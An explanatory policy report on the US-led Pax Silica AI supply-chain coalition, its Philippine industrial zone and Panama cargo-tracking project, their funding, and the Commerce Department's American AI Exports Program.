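Helberg had promised working groups in January too, as a way to avoid "dialogue for the sake of dialogue". Ten months later the governments were still proposing them, but Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reports that the countries will establish joint groups. The groups' value will depend on whether members send officials who can change export rules or approve funding.

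Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the Senate Appropriations Committee, in a statement for fiscal year 2027, called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, though this was committee guidance and not yet an enacted requirement. According to the article, the November declaration did not specify how governments would carry out their promises or how the public could judge the results.

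### The August 2026 letter

Pax Silica has no binding rules, so the department can pressure a member mainly by threatening to exclude it. In August 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), that the department had drafted a letter making that threat. According to the report, the draft warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment" that a country cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it.

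The letter is clearly aimed at China, although it does not mention the country. In July Xi Jinping had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models, the kind that anyone can download and run. Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member since June, had also joined the organization. An American official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

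Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The draft had no date, and the department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

The draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement, some of which had never joined Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, would lose only the chance to join later if it were excluded. Members could lose access to shared investments, but that threat is weak until the coalition has more investments to share.

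The letter also goes beyond what members agreed to in the founding declaration, which encourages them to reduce "excessive dependencies" but does not forbid them to join other groups. A government could reasonably object that the department was adding a condition after members had signed.

Kazakhstan would be awkward to punish because Pax Silica wants its minerals. In June, Helberg had announced plans for a joint economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies. Excluding Kazakhstan would weaken the supply chain the department was trying to build, but doing nothing would show other members that they could join both groups.

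### Is the coalition worth joining?

Supporters point out that no country, including the United States, can build the whole AI supply chain alone. Landau called this "our strength, not our weakness". China has already restricted mineral exports in its tariff dispute with Trump, and companies may not know how exposed they are. Helberg said many chip designers cannot tell where the minerals in their products come from, because they deal only with the manufacturer. Governments can pool information about mineral sources, and they can make a new refinery more viable by agreeing to buy from it or to act against dumping.

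The coalition also has diplomatic uses. Helberg noted that Israel and Qatar, whose relations are hostile, had signed the same document for the first time. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents EU membership as a way to strengthen European supply chains and technological sovereignty.

Sceptics reply that most of this cooperation did not need Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute pointed out that the United States already had mining agreements with Australia and Japan, industrial pacts with South Korea and Taiwan, and export arrangements with the Netherlands. But separate agreements cannot easily solve a problem like dumping, where one large buyer can undo the others' efforts. Pax Silica could help if its members adopted common measures, which the declarations so far do not require.

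China objects to Pax Silica. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising trade and technology would "stifle global AI advances". *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on researchers, factories and markets all over the world, and that forcing China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of customers. China's foreign ministry said that nobody should form exclusive blocs around AI.

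The August draft makes it hard to accept Helberg's answer that Pax Silica is "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". A better reply is that China has used its own control over minerals as a weapon and has set up a rival organisation. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading AI models. Still, the Chinese argument about cost is partly right, because a second supply chain will usually be more expensive than the cheapest existing one. Members have to decide how much they will pay for that insurance.

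Allies also have doubts, mostly about the United States. *Pax Silica*, from the transatlantic relations think tank CEPA, says that the membership criteria are unclear, the commitments are vague, and "America First" offers partners little reassurance. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the initiative "good" and "overdue" but asks whether countries should rely on Trump policies that may not last. That concern is reasonable given what happened to the department's 2024 partnership with eight AI companies.

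In Southeast Asia, only Singapore and the Philippines have signed on to Pax Silica. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* explains that governments in the region see membership as a public commitment to the United States and are hedging. Joining was easier for the Philippines, where 76.8% of respondents to a 2026 survey said they would choose the United States over China if forced to.

Pressure to choose could also push countries towards the technology the department wants them to avoid. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), expected much of the world to lean somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models because of growing demand for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over AI. A country can keep running a downloaded model even if its relations with the developer's government break down. The analyst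 Rui Ma made a similar criticism of the August draft, contrasting one side's controlled access with the other's open technology, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*.

Helberg responds to such worries by pointing to Israel and the UAE, which built strong technology sectors with American products and "punch far above their weight". They show that a partner can gain a great deal, but both have unusually close ties to Washington, so they could be poor guides to how it would treat Chile or Greece. Completed projects would probably reassure allies more, because a refinery or chip factory would remain even if the next administration lost interest in the declarations.

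## Pax Silica's projects in the Philippines and Panama, and who pays for them

Two of Pax Silica's projects have gone beyond declarations. In the Philippines, the State Department has arranged the use of 4,000 acres for an industrial site. In Panama, it plans to fund a system that would check cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. The department expects companies to build and operate both. News reports up to mid-November 2026 name no company that has committed to a factory at the site, and no award for the cargo system was publicly known by then.

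### Who controls the Philippine land

The Philippines joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026, and the department announced plans the same day for the coalition's first industrial hub, an "economic security zone" on the island of Luzon. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) gives the zone's area as nearly 1,619 hectares, a little more than a quarter the size of Manhattan. The land is in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The project is overseen by the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a Philippine state agency that mainly redevelops former military bases, including American ones that closed in the early 1990s.

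The two governments describe the deal differently. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg said at *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, a Council on Foreign Relations event held that day, that the Philippines "just gifted us unconditionally 4,000 acres". RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm summarising a Wall Street Journal report, called the site "a U.S.-administered industrial hub on Philippine soil". Beltran, writing in the South China Morning Post, said the site would reportedly operate under US common law.

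The BCDA has given a more limited account, saying that the land will stay under Philippine jurisdiction, that the agency will keep ownership, and that foreign investors can only lease it, as Le (2026) reported in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*. The agency could hardly have offered them ownership, because the Philippine constitution generally bars foreigners from owning land.

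Podcast Digest gives the American version in its summary of Helberg's interview on the podcast No Priors. The department takes the land into custody under the same legal authorities it uses for embassies and consulates, and for now the site counts as diplomatic property. Over the next two years, the governments negotiate taxes for companies and legal protections for investors. Those terms would then last for decades.

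It is unclear how the embassy comparison would apply to a private company making motors for robots. An embassy remains part of the host country's territory, but local police may not enter without permission, a protection meant to let diplomats do their work. "US common law" is also imprecise, because most of the rules that matter to a factory, such as those on tax, labour and pollution, come from statutes.

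Both accounts could be partly true if the BCDA kept the title and the United States held the site under a temporary lease. But neither government has said publicly whether Philippine labour inspectors could enter a factory there or which country's courts would hear an injured worker's claim. EconoTimes' *Manila Protesters Challenge U.S.-Led Pax Silica Plan Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported in November that the BCDA had not settled the site's boundaries or the lease terms after the second year.

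Congress should at least see the agreement, because the disclosure law applies to significant arrangements with foreign governments.

### What companies would build there

The department wants the site to produce inputs for American supply chains in chips, AI and critical minerals. The Philippines has large nickel reserves and already assembles, tests and packages chips, which is the less profitable end of the business. Joshua Bingcang, the BCDA's outgoing chief executive, said the country's chip exports were large but "at the lower range of the value chain", and that the hub was a way to move up. Helberg has also singled out robot parts, such as motors, magnets and actuators, because China dominates that industry.

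*Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites official forecasts of about 200,000 direct jobs and roughly $70 billion of investment over ten years, from a Philippine Senate hearing on 14 August. That is $350,000 per job, which is plausible for industries with expensive machinery. Both figures are estimates of what the site might attract, and no investor has promised them.

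The clearest commercial commitment so far is a contract won by a Saudi firm to supply 500 megawatts of solar power. Gulf News' *Why the Philippines could become a critical link* reported that Helberg visited the site on 30 May to unveil a ceremonial marker.

It is not surprising that there are no tenants yet. A chip factory takes years to build and many more to repay its cost, so its owners will want to know their tax rate, the length of their lease and where they can settle a dispute. The governments have given themselves until about April 2028 to agree on those terms. Companies may then have to decide whether to invest as both governments that made the deal are leaving office, since President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s single term ends in June 2028 and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

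### The protests

Opposition to Pax Silica grew through the second half of 2026. In July, *Philippines' Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral 'plunder'* (Beltran, 2026) reported that critics thought the authorities were insincere about addressing affected communities' concerns. Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila on 13 August. At the start of September, Indigenous communities and campaigners formed an opposition network (Rodriguez, 2026, *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica*). The network now has more than 70 member organisations, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

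The biggest protests came in November, before Trump arrived in Manila on the 16th for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders. The women's organisation GABRIELA led a march on 9 November. Le reported thousands of protesters over the following week, while Maxwell reported tens of thousands.

On 15 November police broke up a workers' march. Center for Environmental Concerns' *Environmentalists Stand with Workers, Farmers and Indigenous Peoples against Pax Silica* (2026), a statement by a group campaigning against the project, accuses the police of violence and of blocking delegations from two regions. Daily Tribune's *No to Pax Silica*, a newspaper coverage page, lists a human rights alliance's demand that police release three students arrested at a peaceful protest. The environmental group's statement also mentions the "possible signing" of a framework agreement during Trump's visit, which suggests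 the main terms were still unsigned seven months after the announcement.

The broadest objection concerns sovereignty. Cathleen De Guzman, who convenes the opposition network, told Le that the project was dragging the Philippines into the rivalry between the United States and China. *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a policy brief by the Center for Environmental Concerns, argued that the country would supply land, labour and minerals while foreign companies and well-connected Filipinos took most of the value. The BCDA's answer about ownership and leases deals with only part of this objection, because a site that exists to make the United States less dependent on China is part of their rivalry regardless of who owns the land.

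The land issue matters most to the Aeta (also spelled Ayta), an Indigenous people. Bingcang said the project would displace no Indigenous communities because the site is public land that a 1992 law set aside for industry. But Antonio Tinio, a member of the Philippine House of Representatives, told Le that people who have lived in the area for generations have a pending application for recognition of their ancestral domain. The BCDA controls the land under the 1992 law, but that does not mean nobody lives there.

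Estimates of how many people the project would displace range from hundreds of Aeta to thousands of Indigenous people and farmers. Members of the Aeta community say the BCDA is already pressing them to leave. Le saw a letter in which the agency told a resident that the New Clark City project would affect the land they occupied. The letter may concern another part of New Clark City, but residents cannot easily check the BCDA's promise until the agency sets the hub's boundaries.

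Philippine law normally requires the free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) of Indigenous people for projects on their ancestral land. *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub* (Eco, 2026) examined new government guidelines for obtaining that consent. A critic named Claver told Eco that the process now catered to corporations and no longer let Indigenous peoples refuse.

Water is another concern, as the BCDA expects the finished hub to use 65 to 90 million litres a day. Le compares this with the consumption of 600,000 households, but that would be at most 150 litres per household, closer to what one person uses in a day. The correct comparison is probably with 600,000 people, which is still a large city. Bingcang said the agency would collect surplus water from local waterways, treat it and recycle it for industry. That could work in the rainy season, but it would be harder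 in a dry year, when farmers want the same water. Chip factories also need extremely pure water and produce wastewater that contains chemicals, as the campaign group's brief points out.

The hub's power demand could reach 3 gigawatts, equal to the output of three coal plants. The Saudi contract would cover at most a sixth of that, and nothing at night unless the firm adds storage. The BCDA has also discussed a plant that would burn liquefied natural gas. De Guzman asked why the government could find water and energy for the hub when many Filipino families lacked both. New supply for the hub could also serve its neighbours, but that depends on who pays for the plants and pipes, which the BCDA has not explained.

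Le's report includes replies from the BCDA but none from the State Department. In April, before the August protest at the embassy, Helberg was asked whether anti-American feeling was hindering commercial diplomacy. He pointed to the gift of the land and said, "I think it's going pretty well." The department may prefer to let Manila answer its own citizens, but American officials made the strongest claims about the land, and a BCDA official cannot fully correct those.

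### How the Silicon Highway would work

The second project is a computer system for cargo, which the department calls the Silicon Highway. It would begin with Panama's ports and customs service and could later spread to other countries. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that Helberg cited his visit in May and the country's interest in the programme as reasons for choosing Panama. About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal.

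An AFP report in Malay Mail (2026) described the system as a kind of digital passport for electronic components. The U.S. Department of State set out what it wants in a call for proposals, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026). A shipment would pass through three stages.

1. **Paperwork.** The system collects the documents that shippers already file, such as cargo manifests and security declarations, along with optional ones such as invoices. An AI model compares them, looks for inconsistencies and gives the shipment a risk score. Customs, tax and port officials see the results.
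2. **Inspection.** AI models examine X-ray images and detailed photographs for signs that the contents differ from the declaration, for example in quantity or density. Companies whose goods pass can join a register of trusted shippers, and customs officers can send their cargo through a "Fast Lane".
3. **Tracking.** Each time the goods change hands, the system adds an entry to a log that runs from the freight depot to the destination port.

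Whoever handles the cargo digitally signs the log entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. If a smuggler later edited an entry to hide a stop in another port, the signature would no longer match.

A signature shows who made an entry but not whether it is true. If a freight company packs banned chips in a box and signs a declaration that they are cooling fans, the log will keep the false declaration exactly as signed. The inspection stage is partly meant to catch this. Inspectors could probably tell a fan from a circuit board on an X-ray, but they would have more trouble telling an advanced AI chip from an older one of similar size.

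Panama is a sensible place to test the system on minerals, power equipment and other heavy goods, but a less obvious place to test it on advanced chips, which are light and valuable and usually travel by air. The department also plans to include air cargo data in the system.

### Who would control the data

The department presents the platform as an alternative to the logistics system of unnamed "strategic competitors", which it considers insecure and a possible tool of coercion. The department almost certainly means LOGINK, a logistics platform backed by the Chinese state. Shipping records can show who supplies a company, how much it buys and when it is short of parts, so a government that could read them for a large share of trade would know a great deal about other countries' industries.

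That worry applies to an American platform too. In its call, the department did not specify who would store the records or which foreign officials could search them. It kept its rights to use intangible property created under the award, citing a federal rule that also lets the government obtain and use data produced under such awards. Before the system starts, Panama and the shippers should settle whether "data produced" would include a Korean manufacturer's invoices.

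The company that runs the platform could have a conflict of interest. A logistics firm, for example, might score its competitors' cargo. One prospective applicant asked about this and suggested safeguards, including outside audits and an independent review of the operator's own shipments. In its published answers to applicants, the U.S. Department of State said that they must disclose such conflicts and that it would write any necessary safeguards into the award. Other shippers will therefore have no part in negotiating the rules.

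Neither document includes an appeal process for wrongly flagged firms. False alarms could be common even if the AI is accurate, because most cargo is legitimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 shipments have a problem. A model that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so more than four in five flagged shipments would be legitimate.

Bureaucracy Times noted that the proposal does not give the AI legal authority to approve or reject cargo, and that customs decisions would still depend on national law. If customs officers seized a company's goods, the company could therefore challenge the seizure under Panamanian law. A company that never gets into the Fast Lane would have less protection, because its goods would still arrive, but later than a rival's, and there might be no official decision to appeal.

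Under a workable procedure, the firm would learn that the system had flagged it, see the data responsible, and have a human official review the case by a deadline. The department could require all this in the award. It listed shipments screened, precleared and flagged as examples of what the operator should count. It should add the number flagged by mistake, because without that number nobody can tell whether the system works.

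### The competition and the listing that showed $0

The department opened the call for applications at the start of July and was answering applicants' questions by 17 July. On 12 August it announced that it was working with Congress to seek "up to $50 million" for the project. Applications closed on 20 August, so firms that learned of the call from the August announcement had eight days to design a customs system for several countries. This put them at a serious disadvantage, especially as the department posted a revised call six days before the deadline.

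Only American companies, nonprofits and universities could apply. The department planned one to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, lasting about two years. The $50 million has to cover Panama and any later countries, and the winners would work on both phases.

The awards would be cooperative agreements, under which the department approves each stage of work before the next begins. One applicant asked why the department was not using a procurement contract. The department answered that the benefits would not go "solely" to the United States, because Panama and other partners would share them. The legal test is instead the main purpose of an award, but a system that Panama's customs service will use probably meets that test too.

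The choice affects what companies can earn. The department will reimburse costs but will not fund a project designed to make a profit. The operator may collect fees from users but must account for them. After the pilot, someone other than the US government has to pay, which could be Panama or the shippers. A company that had already connected its software to every port would be in a strong position to charge them.

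A panel of government experts scores the applications out of 100, but the scores are advisory, and Under Secretary Helberg makes the final decision. Applicants could gain five points by contributing $25,000 or more from other sources. A bidder for the full $50 million could therefore earn the same five points by adding $25,000, or 0.05% of that amount, as by adding $25 million.

The public listing for the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) shows three expected awards but expected funding of $0. The department probably left the field at zero because it had not yet secured the money. In the call, it described the $50 million as "pending availability of funds". The August announcement did not commit any money.

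The department hoped to start work on 30 September, the last day of the government's fiscal year, and promised to notify unsuccessful applicants by 30 November. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that the department had chosen a recipient, obligated any money or started work. It added that an award could exist even if a search of public records doesn't find one. The department may have chosen a winner without announcing it.

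### Tracing the $250 million fund

The money for the Silicon Highway is part of the Pax Silica Fund, whose description has changed since Helberg first mentioned it. On 23 March 2026, he presented the fund's $250 million as the US contribution to the Investor Consortium. Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund* reported that he wanted to make "joint investment decisions" with the consortium's members and was seeking as much as $1 trillion in commitments, though another version of the story counted assets that the investors already manage.

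Three days later the department announced a fund for minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing. Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* quotes the department's statement that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance funding". By summer the department was describing the fund as "seed funding for innovative pilot projects". A department that pays for a pilot usually gets reports and perhaps some software, rather than the share of profits that an investor in a mine expects. The public statements do not make clear how much of the $250 million will go to each purpose.

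The table shows the fund and the cargo project at each of the four stages of federal spending. The $50 million is part of the $250 million, so adding them would count the $50 million twice.

| Stage | Pax Silica Fund | Silicon Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $250 million, March 2026 | Up to $50 million, August 2026 |
| Appropriated | At least partly from 2022 CHIPS Act money; amount not public | CHIPS Act money, if available |
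| Obligated | No public total | No award verified by 17 November |
| Disbursed | No public total | No payment verified |

Pax Silica's most certain funding is the money Congress has already appropriated for the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which the department has named as one source. Pax Silica may therefore not need a new law to begin. But $250 million would be half of the fund's five-year total, and other programmes draw on the same money. The department has not published how much remains.

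At the April event, Jeremy Lewin, a senior official for foreign assistance, recalled that Helberg asked to start obligating the money a week after announcing the fund. Lewin presented this as a welcome change of culture, and slow contracting does make the department miss opportunities. Eight months later, however, the public still cannot see how much the department has committed. Bureaucracy Times examined the available records and could not establish how much Congress had appropriated for the fund or how much the department had obligated or paid out.

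### An answer to the Belt and Road?

Helberg presents these projects as an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative, under which Chinese banks and state-owned companies have financed and built ports, railways and power plants in more than 100 countries. In his account, Chinese firms overcharge, bring their own workers and leave the host country with debts that can lead to Chinese ownership. Under Pax Silica, private American companies would invest alongside the host country and share the gains.

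Part of that criticism is fair. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that some partner countries complain about the cost of Belt and Road projects and struggle to repay the loans. Italy left in 2023, and Panama announced in 2025, under American pressure, that it would leave too. China replies that the programme has boosted global development, and points to the bridges, railways and ports built under it.

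No one has reported a large American loan that Manila would have to repay for the Philippine site. If companies pay for their own factories, they will also lose their own money if a project fails. But the Philippines is contributing 4,000 acres of land, and its agency is responsible for finding water and electricity. If the companies don't come, the country will have tied up that land and perhaps moved some of its residents for nothing.

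Foreign control of land is also one of American officials' objections to the Chinese programme. They often cite Sri Lanka, which leased the port of Hambantota to a Chinese state-owned company for 99 years. The Philippine arrangement could be milder, but Helberg's talk of an unconditional gift makes it sound worse. Publishing the agreement would help to address that comparison.

The American model's greatest weakness is that the department cannot order a company to build. The Chinese government can tell a state-owned firm to start work on a railway that may never make money. Helberg considers the lack of such firms a strength because he thinks projects that companies choose are more likely to last. He may be right about the projects that go ahead, but $250 million will not attract investors to many unprofitable sites.

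The department wants more zones like the Philippine one, including one planned for Kazakhstan, about which few details are public. Kazakhstan is also among the 21 countries and economies the department listed for the cargo project, so it could eventually use the Silicon Highway to track its minerals.

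## The American AI Exports Program and the department's part in it

The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department runs the government's main programme for selling American AI abroad. Under the American AI Exports Program, Commerce approves groups of companies that together offer a complete AI system, and US officials promote those systems to foreign buyers. Commerce approved the first 33 groups in November 2026, by which time the programme's official name was the American SI Exports Program. The order behind the programme gave the Secretary of State many duties but few powers.

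### What the July 2025 order gives each department

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce sets up the programme, invites proposals and decides which ones to support. Commerce must consult the Secretary of State when setting up the programme and when evaluating proposals, but State cannot block a choice.

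State leads on strategy and on coordinating finance. Its Secretary chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), a committee of agencies that a presidential memorandum established in 2024 under an earlier law on commercial diplomacy. The EDAG coordinates the loans, insurance and other federal financing available to the chosen packages. In consultation with the group, the Secretary of State must also:

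- develop and carry out a single government strategy for exporting American AI and its technical standards;
- bring together technical, financial and diplomatic resources so that companies can deploy the packages faster;
- coordinate US participation in international AI initiatives and in partnerships with particular countries;
- help partner countries adopt regulations, data policies and infrastructure that suit American AI;
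- analyse foreign rules and technical barriers that put American products at a disadvantage;
- work with the Small Business Administration to encourage investment in small American AI companies.

The America First Policy Institute is a think tank that supports the programme. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* suggests that diplomatic help could include discouraging burdensome foreign regulation and giving countries incentives to adopt the packages.

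These duties are harder to carry out because the department does not control the financing. The order provides no new money and leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged. The Secretary of State can ask a government bank to finance a data centre in Indonesia, for example, but the bank decides whether to do so.

| Stage | Who decides | State's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing packages | Secretary of Commerce | Advises, as do the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House science office |
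| Licensing AI chips | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Reviews applications and can object |
| Licensing military technology | State | Issues the licence |
| Financing | Government banks and development agencies | Chairs the group that coordinates them |
| Promotion abroad | Commerce's commercial officers and US embassies | Runs the embassies and leads on strategy |
| Buying | The foreign customer | None |

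### Five layers in one package

A "full-stack" package must cover five layers of technology. The table describes each layer, based on the programme's page, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, and adds what it might mean for a group of hospitals.

| Layer | What it includes | In a package for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Data centres, cooling, chips, servers, storage and networks | Servers in a local data centre |
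| 2. Data | Tools to collect, clean, label and manage data | Software that puts patient records into one format |
| 3. Models | Large general models or more specialised ones | A language model that can read medical notes |
| 4. Security | Protection for the models, data and infrastructure | Controls on who can see a record |
| 5. Applications | The finished product that people use | An assistant that drafts referral letters |

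Few companies make all of this themselves, so companies apply as a consortium. The consortium needs no particular legal structure. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, gives the detailed rules in its notice *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). One member, the "anchor", submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main office in the United States and cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign company.

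Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Some applicants may struggle to meet this test because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but a package that falls short can still win approval.

The rules on China are stricter. No company based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may be a member, subcontractor or local partner. Applicants must also disclose any hardware from such a company. Commerce will reject any package that uses a Chinese open-weight model. A consortium could build its package around an open-weight model from a friendlier country, such as France, if an American company adapts, secures and supports it.

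Commerce also allows an exception for what it calls "National Champion Enterprises". A foreign company can supply most of the hardware, or the AI model itself, if Commerce decides this serves the US national interest. The exception applies only to packages for that company's home country. It could help in a country such as South Korea, where the government may want local firms to do a large share of the work.

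### From the call to the first 33 consortia

Commerce missed the order's first deadline, 21 October 2025, for establishing the programme. Nearly a month later, it was still collecting views on how the programme should work. Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025) reported that companies had until 13 December to comment and that some in the industry found the plans unclear.

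The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It brought in 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Officials planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 calendar days. On that schedule, a complete application submitted on the last day should have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce named the first consortia eight weeks after that, on 16 November.

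The process resembles accreditation more than a competition. Commerce does not rank the proposals or limit the number of winners, and it says it will approve any proposal it finds to be in the national interest. The first 33 approvals equal about 42% of the applications. More may follow, since unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). AMD, which designs AI chips, leads the most. The other lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, the data company Snowflake and the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. A company can belong to several consortia, so the 33 packages may include many of the same chips and models.

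The business software company Salesforce, for example, has a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and uses Informatica to manage data. Its AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*).

### What approval is worth

An approved package joins a "menu" that American officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, a place at promotional events, faster handling of export licences and referrals to government lenders. Commerce promises at least one of these benefits, but only when officials think it would serve the US interest.

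An approved consortium still has to persuade a customer to buy. Commerce says in its notice that it does not guarantee a licence, a loan or diplomatic support for any particular deal. It may also support an American competitor from outside the programme.

That last point could put embassies in a difficult position. If a health ministry wants an AI system, several consortia on the menu might bid to supply it. An ambassador who supports one of them will annoy the others, but simply recommending American products gives none of them much of an advantage. The department already has too few trained staff for its commercial work, and comparing 33 technical packages will give them more to do.

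Priority treatment for export licences is probably the most valuable benefit for companies that sell chips. The law firm Pillsbury notes that it covers licences from State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls as well as from Commerce. A consortium that offered a military application might therefore need the State Department's approval. Priority treatment speeds up the review of an application but doesn't change the licensing rules.

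Those rules tightened three days after Commerce named the consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Commerce considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach unauthorised users. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own operations there without a licence if they meet reporting requirements.

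The rule complicates the State Department's diplomacy. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, in which governments promised to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Less than a year later, Commerce put Singapore on a list of risky destinations. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Commerce could do so without consulting the State Department.

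Financing comes mainly from two government bodies. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American products or guarantees their loans, while the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects abroad and insures them against political risks. For example, if a foreign hospital group defaulted on a guaranteed bank loan for American servers, EXIM would repay the bank.

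In May 2026 the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) launched an initiative for AI exports that it said could unlock "potentially billions in financing". Reuters reported that it would offer insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for longer ones. It was not yet clear which companies and countries would benefit.

These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. *America's AI Exports Program*, a March 2026 report by the think tank Institute for Progress, put the two agencies' combined funding at about $305 billion over six years. That is roughly $51 billion a year for projects of every kind, including ports and power plants. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans are unlikely to change where Microsoft builds its data centres, but they could help a smaller company win a customer who has trouble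 borrowing.

The full-stack requirement does not suit every buyer, because a small country may want a translation tool but not a data centre. Commerce therefore planned a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form to pursue a specific deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the customer wants. Commerce planned to open applications on 30 November 2026.

### The UAE deal and its data centre campus

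A deal that predates the programme shows how much work a large sale can take. In May 2025, while Trump was visiting Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI partnership. Its centrepiece is a campus of data centres that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the Institute for Progress, the US government had spent a year in intensive, high-level talks with the UAE before the visit.

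The Abu Dhabi AI group G42 agreed to build the campus, and American companies would operate much of the computing there. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle would run on Nvidia chips, with SoftBank and Cisco as partners. The companies planned to start operating the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full campus, in 2026.

After the announcement, each exporter still needed a licence from Commerce before it could ship the chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. Microsoft said it received some licences in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. In November Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year it could have received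 under the reported agreement.

The main security concern was that chips or computing power might reach China. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the technology. Commerce made G42's approval conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. G42 later proposed the chip-tracking system that it promoted through Pax Silica.

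The November 2026 rule on remote access also limits chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could therefore put its chip supply at risk by renting too much capacity to a Chinese customer, even if the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi.

The State Department's formal role in the UAE deal was limited to taking part in licence reviews. Commerce issued the licences that gave the partnership its practical value. The State Department's embassy deals with the Emirati government every day, and the department brought the UAE into Pax Silica in January 2026, eight months after the deal.

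Outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips have arrived, because Commerce normally keeps individual licences confidential. The power the campus uses will be a better measure of progress than the 5 gigawatts announced.

Commerce has since made a similar arrangement with neighbouring Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November agreement with Qatar's government to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Qatar had also joined Pax Silica in January. The State Department got both countries to sign a non-binding declaration, and Commerce controlled access to the chips their governments wanted.

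### Would companies make these deals anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, accept the strategic reasons for exporting American AI. But they warn that the government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway, then take credit for them. They want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft by directing support to places where it can change the outcome.

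This concern is reasonable. The Institute for Progress found that in 2025 American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States. Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme's rules favour companies like these, because the anchor that leads a consortium must confirm that it has experience of selling abroad. A young company that has never exported therefore cannot lead one, though it might need an ambassador's help the most.

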